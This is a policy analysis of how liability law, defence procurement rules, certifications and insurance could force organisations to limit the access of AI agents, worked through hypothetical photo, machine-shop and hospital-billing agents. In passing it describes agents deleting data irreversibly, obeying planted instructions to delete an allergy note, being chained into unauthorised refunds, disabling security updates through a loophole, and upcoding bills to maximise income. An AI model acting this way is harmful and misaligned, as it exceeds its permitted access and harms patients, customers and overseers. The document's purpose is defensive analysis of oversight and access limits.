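A new EU directive instead holds suppliers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A chart from IAPP (2024) shows that the directive covers software and AI systems, including those run as online services, but excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially.

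A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people can expect or that the law requires. Suppose a family buys an app with an agent that sorts photos into albums. The agent can also permanently delete photos, and one day it deletes 10 years of them. The family could argue that people don't expect a sorting app to erase their photos for good, and that the vendor could have left out the delete function or added an undo period. The vendor might reply that most customers want the app to remove duplicates. The court would in effect decide whether the agent had too much access, without having to decide whether the vendor was careless.

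The directive covers few of the losses that agents have caused at companies. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or personal injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data "not used for professional purposes". A wedding photographer who lost her clients' photos through the same app couldn't claim for them under the directive, and neither could businesses like PocketOS, its car rental customers or the hair salons.

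The gym member would probably fail too, even under EU law. A lost place on a waiting list isn't among the kinds of damage the directive lists, and OpenClaw might fall within the open-source exception. The directive also covers components, so a claimant might try to hold the supplier of the underlying model liable. But the claimant would struggle to show that the model was defective if the harm came mainly from the access that OpenClaw and the booking system gave it.

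For high-risk AI systems, the words "that the law requires" could connect the directive to the AI Act. If a vendor breached Article 9 of the Act by leaving an unnecessary and dangerous function in a system, an injured person could use that breach to argue that the system was defective. This argument won't be available until the Act's high-risk duties apply.

The directive targets manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it does little to make an organisation that only uses an agent justify the access it chose. If a hotel gives a well-designed agent access to all its guests' files and the agent leaks them, the guests would probably have to rely on data protection law or national negligence law.

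### Rulings so far

The reports on the four incidents don't mention a lawsuit, let alone a ruling on whether an agent had too much access. There may be cases elsewhere, and some disputes will have ended in private settlements or arbitration. The Air Canada decision helps show who is responsible for an AI system, but it concerned wrong information on a website, so the tribunal didn't have to consider what the chatbot could access.

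Judging by these incidents, such rulings may be slow to come. Lemkin and PocketOS got their data back. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about its outage. The gym member may not know why the reservation disappeared. A claimant with a large, permanent loss would have much more reason to sue, but if that claimant was a business, its contract might require arbitration, which wouldn't set a precedent.

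Until a court decides such a case, lawyers have to argue from general principles and older cases about other technologies. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, points out that software can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. The possible defendants are therefore the user, the assistant's developers, the model's supplier and the gym, and there is little settled law on how to choose among them.

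## Government procurement and security certification

A customer can refuse to buy from a company whose access controls are too weak before any harm occurs, while a negligence claim usually has to wait for harm. The US government does this on a large scale by making least privilege, a control from a government catalogue, a condition of many defence contracts. Contractors accused of falsely claiming to meet such conditions have paid millions of dollars. In July 2026, however, the Department of Defense suspended the outside assessments meant to check most of the contractors that hold sensitive information.

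Suppose a machine shop makes parts for a missile manufacturer. It uses an AI agent that reads the drawing of a part, looks up the price of materials and drafts a quote. The agent's account can open every drawing on the shop's server, most of which are unrelated to the quote it is drafting.

### From a catalogue to a contract

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. One of them, AC-6, limits users, and processes acting on their behalf, to the access they need for their assigned tasks. This covers software more clearly than New York's rule for financial firms does. The shop's agent would be a process acting for the estimator who asked for the quote.

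Private companies don't have to use the catalogue, but federal agencies must apply it to their own systems. Agencies don't always need AC-6, because NIST includes it in the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems but not in the one for low-impact systems, where a failure would do limited harm.

A shorter standard, SP 800-171, adapts the moderate baseline for contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as technical drawings. Revision 2 has 110 requirements, including least privilege (3.1.5). A standard clause in defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, obliges contractors to implement them. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) notes that the clause also applies to certain subcontractors, so it may bind a machine shop that has never dealt with the Pentagon.

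The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme is meant to verify that contractors follow the clause. It makes compliance a condition of doing business with the department, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* (2026). Level 1 covers less sensitive contract information and includes basic measures such as limiting access to authorised users. Level 2 covers CUI and follows SP 800-171. Contractors must also affirm their compliance every year, and those that fail can lose contract awards and extensions, according to Taft's *Are you CMMC Ready?* (2025).

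### How an assessor tests least privilege

NIST's companion guide, SP 800-171A, breaks the least privilege requirement into four questions. The first two are whether the contractor has identified its privileged accounts and whether it authorises access to them according to least privilege. The other two are whether it has identified its security functions, such as creating accounts or configuring logs, and whether it authorises access to those functions in the same way.

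An assessor can answer these questions by examining documents and settings, interviewing staff and testing the controls. At the machine shop, the assessor might ask for a list of administrators, compare it with their jobs, and then try to change a security setting from an ordinary account.

The four questions focus on powerful accounts, so the shop might do well on all of them if the agent's account can open every drawing but has no administrator rights. Requirement 3.1.2 also limits users to the types of transactions and functions they are permitted to carry out, but the shop decides what to permit.

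A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, including three for least privilege. Under CMMC, a contractor with at least 88 points can pass Level 2 conditionally and fix the remaining problems within 180 days, but it generally can't postpone a requirement worth more than one point. A contractor that met every requirement except least privilege would therefore fail with 107 points and couldn't win a contract that required Level 2.

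### The agent's account

SP 800-171 wasn't written for AI agents, but several of its other requirements would affect the shop's agent. One, least functionality, requires contractors to configure systems to provide only essential capabilities, which here means functions and services, not a model's general ability. An agent that prepares quotes doesn't need a tool for running shell commands, so this requirement is close to OWASP's advice on excessive functionality. Least functionality is worth five points, more than least privilege.

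The shop must also be able to trace actions to individual users, so the agent shouldn't share a login with the estimators.

How far the shop must narrow the agent's access depends on how the shop describes the task. Access to every drawing may be defensible if the task is "prepare quotes", but not if it is "quote this bracket". *The CMMC Phase II Suspension* (Verna, 2026) recommends granting access separately for each request, which would favour the narrower description, but the requirement doesn't clearly go that far. Verna markets products for Akamai, a security company.

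Some information is also hard to divide. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports on testimony that Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machining company, gave to a House subcommittee in November 2026. She said contractors are often told to share only what a supplier needs, but they can't redact an engineering drawing without removing details that matter for manufacturing. The shop's agent may likewise have to read a whole drawing to price one part. Witnesses at the same hearing complained of inconsistent markings on CUI, which can lead a company to secure an entire package when only a little of it needs protection. If the shop used those markings to decide what its agent could open, errors in the markings would become errors in the agent's access.

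Under these requirements, the shop doesn't have to show that it needs an agent or that a weaker model couldn't prepare the quotes. An estimator doesn't have to approve each quote.

### The suspension of outside assessments

Phase 1 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which focused on self-assessments, began on 10 November 2025 (Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, 2025). Phase 2 was due a year later and would have introduced assessments by accredited outside assessors for most contractors that handle controlled unclassified information. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reports the department's estimate that 37% of the defence industry would need Level 2. Nearly all of these, 35% of the industry, would have needed an outside assessment every three years.

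On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 and all later phases, saying the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Suppliers had complained of costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for audits, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026). A memo of 3 September then told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts and open solicitations. A programme office currently can't make an outside assessment of the machine shop a condition of the contract.

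The shop still has to meet SP 800-171, assess itself and report honestly, and the government still conducts some assessments itself. On 27 October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme. Phase 2 was still on hold at the hearing on 18 November.

It isn't clear how much money the suspension saves. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* gives the Small Business Administration's cost estimates of $593,800 for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two groups are otherwise similar, a business that no longer needs an outside assessor would still pay about two-thirds of the cost. The estimates may be too high for very small firms. The head of a five-person company told the subcommittee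 that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any fixes needed to pass.

### Cloud services under FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) does a similar job for cloud services that federal agencies use. On its traditional route, an accredited assessor, paid by the cloud provider, tests the service against controls from SP 800-53. A federal agency reviews the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse the same evidence, so the provider doesn't need a new assessment for each customer. Least privilege is absent from NIST's low-impact baseline, so it matters mainly for services authorised at the Moderate or High level. The provider must keep reporting on its security after authorisation. A newer route, called 20x, relies more on automated evidence and less on written descriptions.

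An authorisation covers the provider's service, but not every choice the customer makes with it. An agency could buy an authorised AI service and connect it to every employee's mailbox, even though it uses the service only to summarise press releases. The provider's assessor would never see that decision, so the agency's own officials would have to question it when they approved the system that used the service.

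FedRAMP also affects defence contractors, who may have to ensure that an outside cloud provider holding defence information offers protection equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. If the machine shop's agent sent drawings to a model hosted by another company, that company would probably have to meet this standard.

### What a false claim costs

The False Claims Act allows the US government to recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A contractor that asks for payment while hiding its failure to meet security requirements may be liable even if nobody has stolen anything.

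In November 2026 ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle False Claims Act allegations over contracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government alleged that the companies had no proper security plans for long periods, kept defence information with a cloud provider without checking the provider's security, and failed to submit adequate assessments. The government didn't allege a breach, and the companies didn't admit liability.

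Consultants had told ILC in 2018 and 2024 that it lacked dozens of the required controls, which would have given it scores of −59 and 21 out of a possible 110. Each missed requirement deducts at most five points, so a score of −59 means the company missed at least 34. Legal 500 doesn't name access control among the failures, though the missing controls included some meant to prevent unauthorised disclosure.

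Another defence contractor, MORSECORP, agreed to pay $4.6 million (Department of Justice, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*). It had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant put its actual score at −142 in July 2022, and the company took almost another year to correct the figure. Self-assessment is now the normal way to check a defence contractor, and its obvious weakness is that the contractor can report a wrong score.

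Access was more clearly at issue in a case where Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, and its private equity owner agreed to pay $1.75 million (the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*). The government said they gave files containing sensitive defence information to an Egyptian software company whose staff weren't authorised to receive them. Because the case concerned outsiders, the government didn't have to decide how much access an authorised employee or agent needed.

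Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it sold government agencies systems with known vulnerabilities and falsely certified that it met standards including those of ISO and NIST, according to GRC Report's *DOJ Cracks Down on Cyber Lapses*. CISA had warned in 2023 that software on some of Illumina's instruments ran with unnecessary privileges. It is unclear whether that flaw contributed to the settlement.

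Small suppliers aren't exempt from security requirements. The Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* describes a settlement with Swiss Automation over inadequate protection for drawings of parts it supplied to defence contractors.

Insiders have a strong financial reason to report such failures. ILC's former director of cybersecurity brought the case against it and will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the settlement. A former engineering director at Raytheon received a similar share of an $8.4 million settlement covering 29 contracts and subcontracts (Alston & Bird, 2025). Insider reporting makes failures easier to detect than in health privacy, where enforcement suffers because patients rarely find out which files someone has opened. For example, an engineer at the machine shop can see exactly what the agent's account can reach.

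However, the Act punishes dishonesty about controls, not weak controls. If the shop reported that it had failed the least privilege requirement, it could lose the contract but wouldn't have made a false claim about that requirement. And if it sincerely believed that its agent needed every drawing, the government would struggle to prove that it knew otherwise. A consultant's report or a warning email from that engineer would make such knowledge much easier to prove.

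### NIST's unfinished overlays for agents

NIST is developing control overlays that could settle some of these arguments. An overlay adapts a set of controls to a particular kind of system and adds guidance on how to apply them. In August 2025 NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced plans for overlays covering several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. An overlay for single agents could specify, for example, that AC-6 requires an agent's permissions to expire when its task ends. One for multiple agents could set how much authority one agent may pass to another.

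NIST hasn't published either of them. According to DHInsights, it had expected to release its first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026, the project's page listed the concept paper and an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, the kind that makes forecasts or classifications. It still listed the agent overlays as proposed use cases.

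NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that NIST renamed the project, whose old name referred to "AI systems", because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official documents, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) also reports this.

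So far, only the vocabulary has changed. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines SI as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI and doesn't require agencies to alter earlier contracts. The machine shop's quoting agent is therefore a "super intelligence" system in NIST's terms, and a future overlay for "SI agents" would apply to it just as it would to a frontier model.

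Even a finished overlay would be guidance. The shop would have to follow it only if a contract required it, as the defence clause requires SP 800-171.

### Federal rules for buying AI

The main federal rules on AI cover oversight more than access. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The first sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system, assess its impact and provide suitable human oversight. This can limit its autonomy, but the memorandum, like the EU AI Act, requires adequate oversight without requiring that autonomy be limited to what the task needs.

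The impact assessment must also consider whether the model's capability is appropriate. An agency could use this requirement to reject a model that is too weak for benefit decisions, but it doesn't have to show that a weaker model than the one it chose would fail.

The memorandum on buying AI is mostly about competition, rights over data and avoiding dependence on one vendor. It doesn't tell agencies to prefer the least capable model that is sufficient for the task. A further memorandum, from December 2025, affects the choice of language models by requiring the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. An agency could use a frontier model to sort its post and still comply with all three memoranda.

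### Private certificates and insurance

Companies that don't sell to the government face similar demands from their customers. Customers most often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a vendor's controls against criteria that include security. These criteria mention least privilege directly. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months.

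ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certified company has to assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems and assign responsibility for them, but the standard doesn't prescribe the permissions of any particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance for agents, launched a more specific standard, AIUC-1, in 2025. It sets requirements for the data an agent can reach and the tools it can call, and includes technical tests of the agent as well as a review of controls.

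| Check | What the checker sees | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC self-assessment | The contractor's own systems and records | The contractor |
| CMMC outside assessment (suspended) | Documents, interviews and tests, every three years | The contractor |
| FedRAMP | The cloud service and evidence of its controls, with continued reporting | The cloud provider |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The vendor's controls and samples of records from the period | The vendor |
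| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI, with follow-up audits | The organisation |
| AIUC-1 | The agent's controls and its behaviour in tests | The vendor |

In every row, the organisation being examined pays for the examination. An auditor that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one, though accreditation and the risk of being sued discourage leniency. The client also has a lot of say over what the auditor examines. A software vendor could leave its newest agent out of the system covered by its SOC 2 report, and a hurried customer might not notice.

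Even a careful auditor can miss excessive permissions when checking only a sample. Suppose a vendor granted 3,000 permissions, of which 60 (2%) were excessive. An auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 60% chance of picking none of the excessive ones, since 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60. An auditor who does pick one must still recognise it as excessive, which is hard if the vendor's records show that a manager approved it.

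Insurers have a more direct interest in how much access an AI system has, because they pay when something goes wrong. Applications for cyber insurance commonly ask about access controls, and a wrong answer can leave a company without cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, arguing that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation. An insurer could also ask whether any AI agent can delete live data, and charge more if one can.

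An insurer could also refuse to cover agents at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A company with such an exclusion has more reason to limit its agents, because it would bear the losses itself. But no insurer would be checking the agents' permissions as a condition of cover.

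### Whether buyers enforce least privilege

The best argument for using government purchasing power is that it works before anyone is harmed and its effects can outlast the rule behind it. After the Pentagon suspended outside assessments, 78.2% of defence contractors surveyed were still working towards certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Only 10.6% of subcontractors said the larger companies they supply had paused their own certification demands.

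These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because Redspin, which ran the survey, carries out CMMC assessments and benefits if people think everyone still needs one. Another 76.6% of subcontractors had heard nothing from their customers about the pause. Among the larger companies, 23.3% were relaxing their requirements and 39.5% hadn't decided.

The suspension also shows that a buyer's power depends on having enough sellers. Few customers are as powerful as the Pentagon, yet it gave up its main outside check partly because it feared losing suppliers. A hospital or small retailer buying an agent from a dominant software company has far less bargaining power.

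The usual objection is that certificates record policies more reliably than behaviour. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, made a similar complaint about CMMC, saying "Compliance doesn't equal security" and calling the programme a check at one point in time. She wants it to be more dynamic, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The problem is worse for agents than for staff. Many agents pick up new tools automatically whenever a vendor adds them. If the machine shop's agent does this, a three-year certificate could be out of date within a week.

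The objection is too sweeping, because CMMC and FedRAMP assessors also test controls, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers months of operation. An assessor who tries to delete a drawing using the agent's account finds out whether the system blocks the deletion, which a policy document cannot show. But these tests mostly don't check whether the agent needed the access it was given. They can establish that its account opens only what the shop authorised, but the shop may have authorised everything.

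Customers' purchasing power therefore seems fairly effective at making companies control access, but much less effective at making them grant less of it. Customers could do more to reduce access by asking for a different kind of evidence. For example, the missile manufacturer could require the shop to log each drawing the agent opens and the quote it was preparing. The shop would have to explain any drawing opened without a matching quote, and could probably remove the agent's access to drawings not needed for any quote in a year.

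## One billing agent under each set of rules

The hospital's billing agent is a good test case because it handles private records, money and messages from outsiders. Suppose the hospital has cut the agent's excessive access so that it can open only the visit it is billing and can't change anything. The hospital then considers three changes, one at a time: letting the agent edit patient records, letting it refund patients without anyone's approval, and replacing its model with a far more capable one. The binding rules deal mostly with the first change.

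### Write access to patient records

Insurers reject some of the hospital's claims because of mistakes in the patient's record, such as a wrong visit date. The hospital wants the agent to correct these mistakes. The quickest way is to let the agent's account edit the whole record, but it only needs permission to change visit dates and billing codes. With the broader permission, a planted instruction could also make the agent delete a note about a patient's allergy.

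The voluntary guidance favours the narrower permission. OWASP advises developers to limit what each tool's account can change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval before an agent deletes critical records, and IMDA suggests approval for edits to sensitive data. IMDA also suggests that senior leaders set the limits on agents' access to data, so a manager at the hospital might see the reason for the permission, but nobody outside the hospital would have to.

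The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend assigning reading and acting to separate agents. One agent could read insurers' messages and another could make the corrections, so that a planted instruction would first reach an agent that can't edit anything. This works only if the second agent accepts only narrow requests, such as a new visit date, because the first agent can pass the planted instruction on in free text.

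HIPAA's minimum necessary rule doesn't clearly cover editing. The Security Rule requires the hospital to assess the risk and protect records from improper alteration, so the hospital's reasons would probably appear in its risk analysis. OCR would usually see that analysis only after a complaint or a reported breach. The HIPAA settlements and penalties described earlier ranged from $35,581 to $1.19 million.

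A negligence claim could cost more. If a doctor prescribed the wrong drug because the agent had deleted the allergy note, the patient would have a physical injury, so the rule on pure economic loss wouldn't block the claim. Restoring the note from a backup wouldn't help if the patient had already taken the drug. The patient could also point out that the agent could have done the same job with the narrower permission.

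The answer changes in other settings:

- An EU bank whose billing agent could edit customers' accounts would have to limit that power under the DORA standard, which covers more than reading. Its regulator could ask about it at any time.
- A New York lender would have the clearest duty if the agent's account could also change system settings, which would make it a privileged account.
- A defence contractor would have to assess itself. Failing the least privilege requirement could cost it the contract, but the assessment questions focus on administrator powers and might miss an agent that can edit every invoice.
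- An EU hospital probably wouldn't face the AI Act's high-risk duties, because billing isn't a listed use. It might need a data protection assessment of whether the editing is necessary, which the authority would see only if the remaining risk was high.

If the EU hospital's agent also decided who qualified for publicly funded care, it would probably count as high-risk. Its provider would then have to remove avoidable risks from the editing function where technically feasible. Once those duties apply, a breach could lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

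### Refunds without approval

Some patients overpay, and the hospital wants the agent to refund them by itself. This change gives the agent a new action and removes the person who would have checked each refund.

All three sets of security guidance recommend approval for high-impact or irreversible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. OWASP says the approval step can be in the agent's tool or in the system that receives the request. Putting it in the payment system is safer, because the check still works if the agent finds another way to request a payment.

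Approving every refund may not be worthwhile. IMDA gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, and a simple calculation can suggest what that amount should be. Suppose a clerk's check costs $4, 1% of refunds are wrong, and the hospital never gets a wrong refund back. If the clerk catches every mistake, checking a refund of R dollars is worthwhile when

0.01 × R > 4

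or when the refund is over $400. If the clerk catches only half the mistakes, the figure rises to $800. An attacker could still request 100 refunds of $399 and take $39,900 without any approval, so the hospital also needs a limit on the daily total.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related attack. A company gives a customer support agent broad access and connects it to an outside scheduling tool. An attacker compromises the tool and uses the agent's old authorisations, which nobody has rechecked, to reach other agents that handle billing and refunds. Such an attack could reach the hospital's refund agent even if that agent's own permissions were narrow. The payment system should therefore check each refund when the agent requests it.

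HIPAA does little to regulate the refunds themselves. If the agent sent $39,900 to an attacker without exposing patient information, OCR would probably have no case. The hospital would lose its own money, so it has a good reason to limit the agent even without a legal duty. It has less reason to worry about refunds that the agent wrongly refuses, because patients bear that loss, and a patient owed $60 is unlikely to sue.

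An EU bank would face a stricter rule because the DORA standard requires it to separate duties. An agent that could both approve a refund and pay it might violate that requirement. The bank could probably comply by having a separate program approve the payment, since the second approver doesn't have to be human. New York's access rule has no equivalent requirement, although a lender there might have to cover the change in its risk assessment. The defence contractor's access requirements protect information and wouldn't require a person to approve a refund.

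For a high-risk system in the EU, the result would depend on the provider's instructions. If the instructions required approval for each refund, a hospital that removed the approver would be in breach even if every refund was correct.

### A far more capable model

The third change leaves the agent's tools and permissions as they were. OWASP gives the hospital a reason to make this change, because it lists poorly performing models among the triggers for harmful actions. IMDA's factors for judging risk don't include the model's capability.

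The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious, warning that agents may combine tools in unexpected ways or meet a goal through a loophole that defeats its purpose. In their example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts. They recommend probing agents for unexpected abilities and checking whether they can get around safeguards. The hospital should therefore test the agent again with the new model, but none of the three asks the hospital to explain why the old model wasn't good enough.

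If the hospital tells a billing agent to maximise income, the agent might choose better-paid codes that the doctor's notes don't support. A weaker model could do this too, but a stronger one might find more such codes and defend them more convincingly.

If the claims went to a government insurer, the hospital could face a False Claims Act case. Suppose the agent overcharged by $150 on each of 3,000 claims. The government would have lost $450,000 and could recover up to $1.35 million, plus penalties, if it proved that the hospital knew or recklessly ignored the truth. But the liability comes from the false claims, so the hospital would owe the same amount if a weak model had chosen the codes.

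Financial firms come closest to having to justify the new model itself. An EU bank that replaced its agent's model would be changing its software, so it would have to document the purpose and scope of the change and get approval from someone independent of the team that requested it. "Fewer billing errors" might be enough of a purpose. If a vendor changed the model behind a hosted service, the bank might not know there was a change to document. A New York lender would have to update its risk assessment if the new model materially changed the lender's cyber risk, and NYDFS could ask to see the updated assessment.

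Changing the model can also mean sending data to an outside company. The hospital runs its current model on its own systems, but the more capable one might be available only from a vendor, which would become a business associate under HIPAA. If a defence contractor used a vendor's model to handle controlled information, the vendor would probably have to offer protection equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. Neither rule would apply in this way if the hospital or contractor ran the new model on its own servers, however capable the model was.

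In the EU, if the hospital replaced the model in a high-risk system, the change could count as a substantial modification. In that case the hospital would become a provider and would have to produce the technical documentation itself.

### The rules compared

In the table, "actions" means what the agent can change or send, and "silence" means that the text sets no limit and requires no record on that point. The two AI Act rows assume that the use is high-risk and that the duties already apply.

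| Instrument | Data access | Actions | Autonomy | Model choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's lists | Advice | Advice | Advice | Silence |
| Five Eyes guidance | Advice | Advice | Advice | Silence, beyond advice to test |
| Singapore's framework | Advice | Advice | Advice | Silence |
| AFNOR's frugal AI framework | Silence | Silence | Silence | Advice |
| HIPAA minimum necessary rule | Duty to limit | Duty to limit, for the patient information it sends | Silence | Silence |
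| HIPAA Security Rule | Duty to limit | Duty to document | Duty to document | Duty to document |
| New York's Part 500 | Duty to limit | Duty to limit, for privileged accounts | Duty to document | Duty to document |
| Safeguards Rule | Duty to limit | Duty to document | Duty to document | Duty to document |
| DORA standard | Duty to limit | Duty to limit | Duty to limit, only by separating duties | Duty to document |
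| AI Act, provider | Duty to limit | Duty to limit | Duty to limit | Duty to document |
| AI Act, deployer | Duty to limit, for the data used | Duty to limit, by following instructions | Duty to limit, by following instructions | Silence, within the instructions |
| Defence contracts (access requirements in SP 800-171) | Duty to limit | Duty to limit | Silence | Silence |
| Negligence | Duty to limit, if reasonable | Duty to limit, if reasonable | Duty to limit, if reasonable | Duty to limit, if reasonable |

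Many of the duties to document are weak. The HIPAA Security Rule, Part 500 and the Safeguards Rule require the organisation only to consider the change in a general risk assessment, and only if the change affects the security of its data. The assessment could conclude that the more capable model is safer, and the organisation would still have complied.

The entry for negligence and model choice is the most speculative. A court could in principle find that a hospital was careless to use such a capable model, but an injured patient would more likely argue that the model wasn't good enough.

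### Who decides what billing needs

Under nearly all of these rules, the organisation using the agent first judges what it needs. HHS describes the minimum necessary rule's requirements as flexible and tells organisations to evaluate their own practices. The bank writes its own access policy, and the defence contractor decides which functions to permit. The AI Act partly takes this decision away from the deployer, because the provider sets the system's purpose and writes the instructions. But the provider wants to sell the system, so it may not choose a narrower purpose than the hospital would.

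Regulators and courts can disagree with the hospital later, and they would find the first change easiest to judge. An agent plainly doesn't need permission to delete allergy notes in order to correct visit dates, much as Ring's customer service staff didn't need to watch the videos of people who had never asked for help. It is less obvious how many refunds a clerk should approve, or how capable a billing model should be.

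Requiring an independent approver for software changes, as the DORA standard does, is a useful intermediate step. The approver works for the same bank but may be less eager to get the agent working quickly.

### Checks before anyone is harmed

Financial regulators are the most likely to find excessive access early. NYDFS fined OneMain $4.25 million for access and other failures without showing that the access failures had harmed anyone. OCR could also act before harm occurs, but it started no audits in 2024. The defence contractor currently assesses itself in most cases, because in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the CMMC phase that would have introduced outside assessments for most contractors with sensitive information.

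An agent that can edit a bank's billing records may therefore get more scrutiny than one that can edit a hospital's allergy notes, even though a wrong edit to the allergy notes could kill a patient. The difference reflects the regulators' resources and powers more than the risk.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of privileged systems, which could partly make up for this if the hospital paid for them. Negligence law provides no such review, although the hospital may arrange one because it could face a claim.

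### Limits and comparisons

Most of the binding rules take the agent and its task as given, then limit its access. The hospital would have to ask whether the agent needs to edit visit dates, but not whether a clerk or a simple program could correct them instead. The Five Eyes advice to consider alternatives for repetitive tasks applies well to billing, which is highly repetitive. A program with fixed steps could flag a missing date before the hospital sent the claim, and a clerk could fill it in.

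AFNOR also compares alternatives, including solutions without AI, but only for those who want to call a service frugal. In a negligence case, a court can compare the cost of the agent's permission with the cost of a safer method, but only after a loss.

A limit on access is easier to check than a comparison, because a tester can see whether the system blocks a forbidden edit. But the hospital can weaken a limit by describing the task broadly. "Send claims for completed visits" requires no edits, while "resolve rejected claims" requires a few. If the hospital wrote "manage patients' accounts", it could defend the edits and the refunds as part of the agent's job.
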